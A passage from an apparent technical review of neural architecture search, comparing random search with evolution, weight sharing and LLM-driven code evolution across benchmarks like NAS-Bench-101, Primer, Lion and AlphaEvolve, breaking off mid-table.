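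Yang and colleagues also built a deliberately worse set of operations. They replaced the efficient convolutions of the DARTS space with plain ones, including an oversized 11-by-11 filter, and kept only max pooling. The average accuracy of 56 random networks from this space was just 0.18 points lower. They infer that the hand-designed arrangement of the cells accounts for most of the accuracy, but they reached this by elimination, without trying other arrangements. The comparison also somewhat favors the worse set, because plain convolutions have many more weights than efficient ones. Yang and colleagues did not correct for network size, as Radosavovic and colleagues did when they compared whole search spaces.

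In *confopt*, Jha, Moradian and colleagues (2025) report that the DARTS space was still the main test for gradient-based search methods, and that many of the improvements claimed on it fall within the margin of noise. They ran seven of these methods on nine variants of the space, with different depths, widths and sets of operations, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially from one variant to another. A method's place in the standard ranking therefore partly reflects how well it suits one search space.

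The advice to compare with random search has also lasted. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline that often matches or beats structured search on a fixed budget. According to the survey, this is because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices that define a network, and random draws try many different values of those choices even when nobody knows in advance which ones matter.

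### Three competing explanations

Random picks could have done this well for at least three reasons, each with different consequences, so their performance alone does not show that search algorithms contribute little in general.

- **Narrow spaces.** People may have removed the bad networks beforehand. No algorithm could then gain much, though the same algorithm might be valuable in a wider space.
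- **Misleading scores.** Nearly all the tested methods relied on shared weights. If those weights rank networks wrongly, the algorithms would do better with accurate scores, even in the same space.
- **Saturation.** Almost any decent network gets about 97% on CIFAR-10. Some architectures may be much better than others in ways that so easy a test can't reveal.

The accuracies of the 214 random networks are direct evidence that the DARTS space is narrow, at least on CIFAR-10. But an easy dataset would also squeeze the accuracies together, so the cause could be saturation instead. Noise between seeds adds to both problems. To test the role of shared weights, researchers needed search spaces small enough for the best architecture to be known.

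### Misleading scores from shared weights

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues cut the PTB space down to two nodes, which leaves $2! \times 4^2 = 32$ cells, and trained every cell ten times. This took around 5,000 GPU-hours. They then ranked the same cells with shared weights and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. A more tangible figure is the share of pairs in the same order, $(1+\tau)/2$.

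The rank correlation averaged −0.004 over ten runs, so shared weights ordered pairs of cells correctly about half the time, no better than chance. None of the three searches found the best of the 32 cells in any run. DARTS never found one of the top five, and ENAS chose the same cell all ten times. The narrowness of the search space can't account for these failures, because the best cell had a validation perplexity of 65.38, compared with an average of 69.69.

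For images, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, a public benchmark that lists the accuracy of all 423,624 networks in a cell space after training on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation $\tau$ between the shared-weight scores and true accuracy averaged 0.195, which means that about 60% of pairs were in the right order. It was higher in smaller versions of the space, up to 0.441 in one with only 91 networks, so the scores ranked networks less accurately as more of them shared the weights. The team then ran ENAS and NAO again without weight sharing, letting both look up each candidate's true accuracy in the benchmark.

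| Search, ten runs each | Average accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Rank of the best | Chance of beating ten random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, shared weights | 91.83 | 92.54 | 96,939 | 7% |
| DARTS, shared weights | 92.21 | 93.02 | 57,079 | 24% |
| NAO, shared weights | 92.59 | 93.33 | 19,552 | 62% |
| NAO, true accuracies | 93.08 | 94.11 | 3,543 | 92% |
| ENAS, true accuracies | 93.54 | 94.04 | 4,610 | 90% |
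| The whole space | 90.93 | 95.06 | 1 | |

The last column is the chance that ten random networks all rank below the best network from ten searches. For a best network of rank $r$ this is

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{423{,}624}\right)^{10}$$

The best of ten ENAS searches would usually lose to the best of ten random draws when networks are scored with shared weights, but would nearly always win if the scores were accurate. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies for the explanation based on misleading scores. It also limits how much saturation can explain, because this study also used CIFAR-10, and the best network in its search space is four points better than the average one.

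However, ten random draws are a weak baseline for a search that can look up the true accuracy of every candidate it samples. By the rule for the average rank of the best draw, about 120 random lookups would match the best network from NAO's ten runs, and about 90 would match the best from ENAS's. The experiment therefore shows that accurate scores let the algorithms beat ten random draws, but not whether they would beat a random search with the same number of lookups.

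The table also shows that shared weights had some value, since all three searches that used them averaged 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than the space as a whole. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search*, offer a likely reason. In a space of 64 fully trained networks, they found that they could use shared weights to reliably identify the bad networks but could hardly distinguish among the good ones. The ranking from shared weights had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.51 with the true ranking, compared with 0.80 for networks trained separately. The network ranked first using shared weights was, on average, between 16th and 19th in the true ranking, while a random pick would average about 32nd.

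Zhang and colleagues also examined how the scores became unreliable by evaluating all 64 networks after every batch of training data. Each batch updates the weights for one network, and that network usually became the best of the 64 until the next batch moved another to the top. Within the last ten epochs of a single run, the correlation with the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7. The ranking a search produces therefore depends on which networks were trained just before it stopped.

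Poor training settings caused some of the damage, which better settings can repair. In *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS*, Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann (2021) used over 700 GPU-days to test 14 common choices for training shared weights. They measured rank correlation with a variant of Kendall's tau that treats two networks as tied if their accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. With good settings, the correlation reached 0.46 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201, a similar benchmark with 15,625 networks. Random search with these better shared weights averaged 93.12% on NAS-Bench-101, ahead of all three shared-weight searches in the table above. So the evidence that shared weights mislead a search partly reflects how those weights had been trained.

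In the DARTS space, the same repairs brought the correlation to only about 0.19. The explanations are hard to separate here. When Yang and colleagues fully trained the same 32 DARTS-space networks twice, the two rankings correlated at only $\tau = 0.48$, so no low-compute score could be expected to rank the networks well. Shared weights would also contribute little here if they are mainly good for filtering out bad networks, because people have already removed those from the space.

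A search algorithm can make the errors of shared weights worse by closely following the biased scores they produce, and it can then do worse than random search, which ignores those scores most of the time. In results that Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann collected on NAS-Bench-201, ENAS and DARTS both ended at 54.30% accuracy in every run, while random search with ordinary shared weights averaged 87.66%. Jha and colleagues describe a known failure of DARTS in which the search fills the cell with skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and have no weights to train. The finished network then performs badly.

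### Saturation and the choice of yardstick

In the results of Yang and colleagues, the benefit of search, averaged over the eight methods, is close to zero on every dataset. Individual effects are larger on the other four datasets than on CIFAR-10, but some are positive and others negative. This counts against saturation of CIFAR-10 as the main explanation, because benefits hidden by saturation should appear on harder datasets. The evidence is not decisive, because the designers of the methods had tuned their settings on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues kept those settings for the other datasets. A badly tuned search could miss gains that a well-tuned one would find.

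Saturation makes gains in accuracy look small. When random networks already average 97.03%, a perfect search could achieve an $RI$ of only 3.1. The best of the 214 random networks was just 0.53 points more accurate than the average one, but it made 18% fewer errors. Someone who wants the lowest possible error therefore has some reason to search even in the DARTS space, although the training recipe yields a larger gain on either measure.

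### Narrow and wide spaces on ImageNet

In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared search spaces of different sizes on the same dataset. Their system, TuNAS, uses a controller and shared weights, much like ENAS, to search for ImageNet networks that run within a time limit on a phone. The first space came from an earlier project, ProxylessNAS, and used layer widths that people had set by hand to resemble those found by a previous search that used more compute. The second was an enlarged version in which TuNAS had to find the widths itself. The third, based on a network called MobileNetV3, was larger still. For a fair comparison, Bender and colleagues considered only random networks whose running time was within a millisecond of the target. Accuracies are percentages on validation data.

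| Space | Possible networks | Random pick | Best of 50 random | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | $10^{21}$ | 74.1 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | $10^{28}$ | 72.1 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| MobileNetV3-like | $10^{43}$ | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.6 |

TuNAS beat the best of 50 random networks in all three spaces, although the 50 networks took two to three times as much computation as the search. Even the best of 250 random networks trailed it by at least 0.7 points. Shared weights can therefore work in a search if they are trained carefully. Bender and colleagues enabled all the options at the start of training and gradually reduced them to one, so that every shared weight was trained enough. In the enlarged space, this and a similar technique for layer widths together added 0.6 points of accuracy.

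When the ProxylessNAS search space grew, the search method's advantage over 50 random networks doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 points. The dataset, time limit and training recipe stayed the same, so the narrowness of the original space can explain the change, but saturation can't. Narrowness also explains why a method can look worthless in one space and useful in another, though the misleading rankings in small, fully trained spaces show that it can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 results.

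The training recipe also mattered on ImageNet. MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, had a published accuracy of 72.0%, and MnasNet, found by architecture search, had 74.5%. When Bender and colleagues trained both with their own settings, MobileNetV2 rose to 73.3% and MnasNet stayed at 74.5%, so about half of the apparent benefit of the search had come from better training.

The two ProxylessNAS rows also show the pattern from the previous section's invented table in real data. Hand-set layer widths raised the accuracy of a randomly picked architecture from 72.1% to 74.1%. They made almost no difference to TuNAS, which reached 76.3% with the hand-set widths and 76.4% when it searched for the widths itself.

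## Search spaces with fewer human assumptions

When Bender and colleagues enlarged a search space, their algorithm's lead over 50 random networks doubled. This suggests the best argument for search algorithms, that they should contribute more as the space gets wider. The evidence comes from controlled comparisons of algorithms in ordinary search spaces and from spaces whose building blocks are much smaller than the layers and cells described so far.

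### Evolution and random search in the same space

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared three algorithms in the NASNet cell space. Their own algorithm, regularized evolution, keeps a population of 100 trained networks and repeats one cycle:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
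2. Copy the parent and make a small random change, either to one operation or to the source of one operation's input.
3. Train the copy, add it to the population, and discard the oldest network.

The search discards the oldest network rather than the worst, so a network that scored well by chance cannot stay in the population and produce copies for the whole experiment. A design survives only if its copies also score well when retrained. The changes to the copies are random, and Real, Aggarwal and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection".

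Evolution, a reinforcement learning controller and random search each had five runs of 20,000 networks, with identical training code. Evolution improved fastest at the start, but the controller matched its final accuracy, and both did better than random search. In smaller experiments on three versions of the search space, evolution's lead over the controller was clearest in the largest version.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured such a lead in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, using NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark of 423,624 fully trained networks. Each method chose networks by their validation scores from one training run, and the table shows their average test accuracy.

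| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, 2,000 networks | 93.66 | 0.25 |
| Regularized evolution, 2,000 networks | 93.97 | 0.26 |
| Best validation score in the whole space | 94.18 | 0.07 |

The last row is a realistic ceiling. One network reaches 94.32% on the test data, but its validation scores do not single it out.

Evolution closed about 60% of the gap between random search and the ceiling, but its lead was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. If the results are normally distributed, random search would beat evolution about one time in five when each method is run once.

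Random search comes within half a percentage point of the ceiling. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (Cassimon, Mercelis and Mets, 2024) reports an average validation accuracy of 90.24% for the space, with most networks between 85% and 94%, so random search covers roughly nine tenths of the distance from a typical network to the ceiling. Closing the remaining gap would mean 8% fewer errors. That is worth having, but the training recipe made a difference of more than three points in experiments by Yang and colleagues on a different space.

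Half a point is a bigger difference when measured in computation. The best of 2,000 random draws ranks, on average, about 212th in the space by validation score. Random search would have to train every network in the space to be sure of finding the top-ranked one, which Wen and colleagues estimate would take 25 years on one TPU, a Google chip for neural networks. Their method trains 172 random networks, fits a model that predicts accuracy from layout, and trains only the networks with the best predictions. It roughly matched the ceiling after training about 1,000 networks, which would take three weeks at the same rate. In a space like this, a good algorithm mainly saves computation, but if good candidates were far rarer, random search might never find one.

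### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) does not provide neural networks as building blocks. A candidate in its search space is a short program with three functions. Setup initializes the variables, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn adjusts the variables once the correct answer is known. Each line applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices in a small memory. People typically learn these operations, such as multiplication, sines and matrix products, by the end of high school. The list includes no calculus, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to include its own steps for computing derivatives.

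Real, Liang and colleagues used random search to measure how rare good programs are. The first task was to learn a linear relation between eight inputs and one output. They made the search easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and by fixing the program's length. Even so, only one random program in $10^7$ beat a standard linear learner written by hand. For some tasks that they still call trivial, the rate was as low as one in $10^{12}$. At the system's top speed of 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, finding one such program would take about three years.

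Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the first task, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. When the data came from a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution found programs that reproduced the network and also contained backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Evolution had help in rediscovering backpropagation, because the available operations had again been limited, this time to those of a two-layer network.

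The main experiment used nearly all the available operations and started from empty programs. It ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores, using tasks in which programs had to distinguish two classes of small images. On full-size CIFAR-10 images, the best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. The best program normalized its gradients and accumulated its weights during training, two techniques researchers already knew.

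This is strong evidence that selection can succeed where random draws fail, but the result is modest by machine learning standards. Random networks from the DARTS space reach about 97% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a harder task than telling two of them apart.

### Starting from the Transformer

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in a text use information from other positions. In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le produced the Evolved Transformer with an evolutionary search that started from copies of the Transformer and used ready-made layers as building blocks. That search cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). The gradient-based search in the 2021 paper cost about $1,250 and gave slightly better results in three of four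 runs. This compares two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, but it shows that a result of this quality didn't require a very expensive search.

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used smaller building blocks, 39 basic functions from the programming library TensorFlow, such as addition, maximum and matrix multiplication. Attention was not on the list, but a program could build it from these functions. About random programs as long as the Transformer's, the paper reports that 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Small trials of evolution from a random start also failed, so the main search began with copies of the Transformer. It then tried about 25,000 variants, scoring each by how well a small language model predicted text after a fixed amount of computation.

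Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x)^2$$

One of Primer's two changes to the Transformer adds three small filters inside attention, each of which mixes a position with the two positions before it. With about 500 million weights, Primer matched the original Transformer's quality using 4.2 times less computation. It needed about half the computation of a Transformer that included the improvements people had since made by hand.

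A smaller test compares the searched designs with the hand-improved one. Speedup is how many times less computation a model needed to match the original Transformer.

| Design | Source of the changes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | Search over ready-made layers | 1.23 |
| Transformer++ | People | 1.33 |
| Primer | Search over basic functions | 1.72 |

Primer's search, which used smaller parts, found a better model than people had designed, while the Evolved Transformer's search, which used larger parts, found a worse one. The test somewhat favors Primer because Primer's search had run on the same task, whereas the Evolved Transformer came from work on models that turn one text into another, such as translation models.

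People also had to sort through what the search returned. The unedited program multiplied some values by −1.12, which had no effect, and shared certain weights in a way that generally hurt performance. So and colleagues tested the changes one at a time and recommended only the squared ReLU and the filters. A Transformer with just those two changes did about as well as the full program.

Nvidia's Nemotron-H language models of 2025 use squared ReLU. Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish such details, so outsiders can't tell how widely squared ReLU is used.

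### How a long program became Lion

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. The most common one, AdamW, keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and divides it by a measure of their typical size. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched for a better rule among programs of any length built from 45 mathematical functions.

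"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" first sampled over two million random programs, and the best of them was clearly worse than AdamW. It then ran regularized evolution from copies of AdamW. This evolutionary search beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, although each of those had four times as much computation.

The winning program was long, and in such searches about 70% of the statements had no effect on the output. Software removed those automatically. Leaving out the learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), the remaining core was as follows, with $g$ the gradient and $m$ and $v$ two stored values:

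$$
\begin{aligned}
g &\leftarrow \arcsin(\text{clip}(g)) \\
m &\leftarrow 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v \\
v &\leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m \\
\text{update} &\leftarrow m / \sqrt{m^2} \\
m &\leftarrow \cosh(\text{update})
\end{aligned}
$$

Chen and colleagues simplified this by hand:

1. They deleted the last line, because the next training step overwrites $m$ before anything uses it.
2. They deleted the clipping and the arcsine, after finding no loss of quality without them.
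3. They replaced $m/\sqrt{m^2}$ with the sign of $m$, since a number divided by its own size is either 1 or −1.
4. They merged the two averaging lines. Substituting the second line into the third gives $v \leftarrow 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, it becomes $v \leftarrow 0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$.

The published optimizer, Lion, calls the remaining stored value $m$. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and weights $w$, it is

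$$
\begin{aligned}
u &= \text{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) \\
w &\leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w) \\
m &\leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g
\end{aligned}
$$

Most of this was algebra, so the substance of the rule came from the search. But rounding the factor from 0.997 to 0.99 shortened the average from roughly the last 330 steps to roughly the last 100.

Hand-designed optimizers had used the sign of the gradient before. What Lion added was a second mixing ratio, so that the average it uses for the update differs from the one it stores. Earlier searches for optimizers could not have found this, because their spaces did not let a program change how momentum is stored. Chen and colleagues trained the same image Transformer on ImageNet with each of these optimizers:

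| Optimizer | Origin | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | Search over whole programs | 79.46 |
| AdamW | People | 78.89 |
| Lion with one mixing ratio | Lion, cut down as a test | 78.2 |
| PowerSign and AddSign | Earlier search in a narrower space | 77.4 |

The comparison links Lion's gain to a feature that only the wider search space contained, so it is some of the best evidence for reducing human assumptions.

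The gain did not hold in every setting. Among language models with up to 7.5 billion weights trained on a very large dataset, those trained with Lion predicted text as well as those trained with the standard optimizer throughout training, and did slightly better on a set of language tasks. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one value per weight instead of two.

Google used Lion in the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) still cites that use, and adds that the abrupt sign function can keep some models from converging. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates. The paper presents this as independent confirmation, but Lion was already well known by then and may have influenced the search's design. As with squared ReLU, there is little public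 evidence on whether the leading language models of 2026 use Lion.

### Architectures from a grammar

The einspace search space, which Ericsson and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates architectures the way a grammar generates sentences. It starts from a single symbol and applies rewriting rules until only concrete operations remain, such as addition, matrix multiplication, ReLU or a linear layer. One rule, for example, replaces a module with a branching step, further modules, and an operation that merges the branches. At each step, the grammar excludes rules that would produce a broken network, such as one that adds two arrays of different shapes. ResNets and Transformers both lie in this space, and the search can start from them or from random architectures.

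*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) extended einspace to models that predict the next item in a sequence. Such a model must not have access to the items it is supposed to predict. In an ordinary Transformer, masking later positions at one known point inside attention prevents this. A random architecture has no such known point, so the extended grammar tracks which values contain information about the future and prevents later operations from using them. Evolution from a random start then found small models competitive with standard designs. These models had about 300,000 weights on synthetic tests and fewer than 20 million on simple text.

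Woehrle and colleagues used only regularized evolution in these experiments, so their results don't show how well random search would have done in the same space. They also suggest that narrow search spaces are arguably the reason automated search did not discover attention before people did. This is true of the DARTS space, which doesn't contain attention. Primer's space did contain it, but a search from a random start made no progress, so a great idea can be in the space and still be practically impossible to find.

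### The cost of a wider space

The tradeoff can be written down simply. Suppose a share $p$ of the candidates is good enough, and evaluating one candidate costs $c$. Random search then costs, on average,

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

before its first success. No algorithm can succeed with less than one evaluation, so the most that a clever algorithm can save is a factor of $1/p$. About one random network in six from the DARTS space matches the published DARTS result, which leaves room for a sixfold saving at best. In the simplest AutoML-Zero task, the room is a factor of ten million. Widening the space lowers $p$, which makes the algorithm more important and the search more expensive at the same time.

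Researchers can compensate by lowering $c$. The figures below are for one run of each search, and some are calculated from the reported numbers of chips and days. The totals are only roughly comparable because the chips differ.

| Search | Candidates evaluated | Time per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution in the NASNet space | 20,000 | 4 GPU-hours | 3,150 GPU-days |
| Primer | 25,000 | 1.1 TPU-hours | 1,200 TPU-days |
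| Lion | 20,000 to 30,000 | under 20 TPU-minutes | 300 TPU-days |
| AutoML-Zero | around $10^{13}$ | under a millisecond on one core | 50,000 core-days |

AutoML-Zero could search the widest space because its test problems were tiny. But a candidate can do well on small problems and badly on larger ones. Chen and colleagues checked 50 of their searches on a task about 500 times larger than the one used for scoring. In half of them, performance on the larger task started to fall early in the search, while the score on the small task kept rising. They had to filter the results through a series of increasingly large tasks, and the whole project took about 3,000 TPU-days.

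Some fields have no quick way to test candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of program search out of its experiments, partly because scoring each candidate in reinforcement learning usually requires compute-intensive simulations.

A good starting point raises $p$ instead. Good programs are very rare overall but much more common among close variants of AdamW or the Transformer. Both of those searches needed the starting point as well as the algorithm, because random programs were nearly worthless without it and the starting point alone was just the existing design. In the invented table earlier, by contrast, a good space and a good search could largely substitute for each other. Language models can also raise $p$ by proposing candidates that resemble what people have written before.

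### Which human choices constrained the results

People still chose the building blocks, the tasks and the scores in all of these projects, but only some of those choices affected the outcome.

Chen and colleagues tried adding loops and conditional statements to their programs, found no improvement, and left them out. Other omissions ruled out whole families of methods. Their set of functions lacked those needed for advanced second-order optimizers, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. AutoML-Zero's programs handled one example at a time, which excluded batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales values using a whole batch of examples. These programs also had no loops, so the search would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately.

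The tasks people set had at least as much influence, and largely determined which techniques the search invented. In one set of AutoML-Zero experiments, Real, Liang and colleagues kept the same operations, algorithm and starting program, and varied only the training conditions. With 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, but with 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that add noise inside the network, a known protection against overfitting, compared with none of 30 when there were 800 examples.

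The score used in Primer's search also influenced its results. The search ran on small models and texts of fixed length. It widened one layer in a way that helped small models but did less for larger ones, and it added a component that cannot handle texts of varying length. The version that So and colleagues recommend omits both. The same score made the main discoveries possible. Squared ReLU and the attention filters slow down each training step, and they help only because the model then needs far fewer steps. Many earlier searches had explicitly rewarded fast steps, which would have counted against both changes.

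## Code evolution on problems formulated by people

The searches that led to Primer and Lion changed programs at random and used a scorer to pick out the few changes that helped. In code evolution, a language model writes new versions of existing code instead. People still choose the problem, decide what counts as a solution and write the scorer. With those choices fixed, researchers can test how much the evolutionary search improves on simply asking the same language model for many programs.

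### One round of the loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that turns any candidate into a score. The starting program can be as crude as a function that returns a constant. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

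1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model proposes edits, each pairing a passage of the parent's code with its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the new program through the scorer, often with easy tests first so that bad programs fail early.
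5. The program and its score go into the database, which favors high scores but also keeps some variety.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program could list the positions and radii directly, but for most of the mathematical problems AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far, and its score is the best arrangement it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tries millions of candidates.

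On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems behind the mathematical discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

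ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to do the same with far fewer programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each program $i$ a weight that decides how often it becomes a parent:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda (F_i - F_{\text{med}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + N_i}$$

Here $F_i$ is the program's score, $F_{\text{med}}$ the median score, $\lambda$ the strength of selection, and $N_i$ the number of offspring the program already has. The first factor favors programs with high scores, and the second favors those with few offspring. ShinkaEvolve also discards near-copies before scoring them, and it chooses among several language models according to how much their edits have improved the scores. With 150 programs, it found a slightly better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's.

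### Two baselines without selection

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether this machinery improves results. Their first baseline sends a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second generates 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran without an error, and adds them and their scores to the prompt for the next 20. After ten generations, it starts over. Neither baseline uses the scores to decide which programs to build on.

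Gideoni and colleagues took nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and gave each method $20 of model use per problem, the same bare prompt and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations on that budget. Poor use of ShinkaEvolve is unlikely to explain the results, since they tuned some of its settings to improve its performance and Lange himself helped with the runs. In the table, an arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

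| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Conditioned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
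| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent samples beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned samples won on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the expense, so four wins against three losses doesn't establish that the simpler method of conditioned sampling is better. But ShinkaEvolve's extra components brought no clear advantage at this budget.

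AlphaEvolve has the best result in five of the nine rows. In four of those (the first autocorrelation inequality, minimum overlap, sums and differences, and the kissing number), none of the $20 searches reached even the record from before AlphaEvolve. The kissing number is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593, against 438 for the $20 searches. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its users supplied more expert knowledge, so we can't tell from the table which of these made the difference. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that all the methods would reach the same ceiling with enough money, but this is still a conjecture for these four problems.

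### Competitions, heuristics and agent designs

The same study repeated the comparison in three other fields, each with its own kind of budget.

Gideoni and colleagues compared two baselines, conditioned sampling and independent sampling, with AIDE, a code evolution system designed for machine learning competitions like those on the website Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU per Kaggle competition. Conditioned sampling beat AIDE on 6 of 10 competitions, while independent sampling beat it on only 2. Programs written in one go almost never ran, because the data had quirks that the competition's description left out. Some form of feedback was therefore necessary, so both baselines included a step in which the model repairs its program until it runs.

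The second domain consisted of ten hard optimization problems from programming contests, where a program must find a good solution because finding the best one is impractical. With 50 programs per problem, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of the 10. One possible reason is that ShinkaEvolve often edits an existing file and so stays close to its starting point, while the baselines write whole programs from scratch. Lange and colleagues had also noticed that most changes in their own runs on these problems stayed close to the initial solution.

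The third task was to design an agent, a program that calls a small language model up to ten times to answer a question from the AIME, a high school mathematics competition. ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS each searched for the best design, scoring each candidate by running it three times on the 30 questions from 2024. On the 2025 questions, every design they selected scored more than ten points lower than it had on the 2024 questions. Each also did worse than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

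Noise explains much of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a design's measured accuracy to 0.5 points takes about 60 passes or more. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so three passes leave about

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{60/3} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

If 50 equally good designs have normally distributed errors of this size, the top scorer will on average appear about 5 points better than it is. The majority vote, which nobody had selected by score, also lost about 5 points, probably because the 2025 questions were harder. The two effects add up to about the drop seen in the searches.

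After ten more evaluations of each chosen design, ShinkaEvolve's designs performed indistinguishably from the independent sampler's. When independent sampling retested its most promising candidates with more passes, it found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. As with shared weights in architecture search, improving the evaluation mattered more than replacing the search algorithm.

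### The uncertainty inequality

The clearest case for the importance of formulation is a problem on which every method tied. It concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For even functions with neither $f(0)$ nor $\hat f(0)$ above zero, the two distances cannot both be tiny:

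$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$$

The problem is to find the largest $C$ for which this always holds. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper limit on $C$, because $C$ can't exceed that function's product. The goal of a search is therefore to find the function with the smallest product.

The space of all such functions is infinite, so someone has to choose a part of it. In 2017 the mathematicians Gonçalves, Oliveira e Silva and Steinerberger used functions of the form

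$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2} \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are Hermite polynomials, a standard family. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is just $A(f)^2$. Requiring $f(0) = 0$ ties one of the four coefficients to the others, which leaves three numbers to choose. Their best choice gave 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept the formulation and reached 0.3521, and so did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

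Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by letting the sum run to $n = 7$ and rescaling the polynomials, whose huge coefficients had caused numerical errors. The new space contains every function in the old one, since the extra coefficients can be zero. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482.

| Change | Bound before | Bound after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
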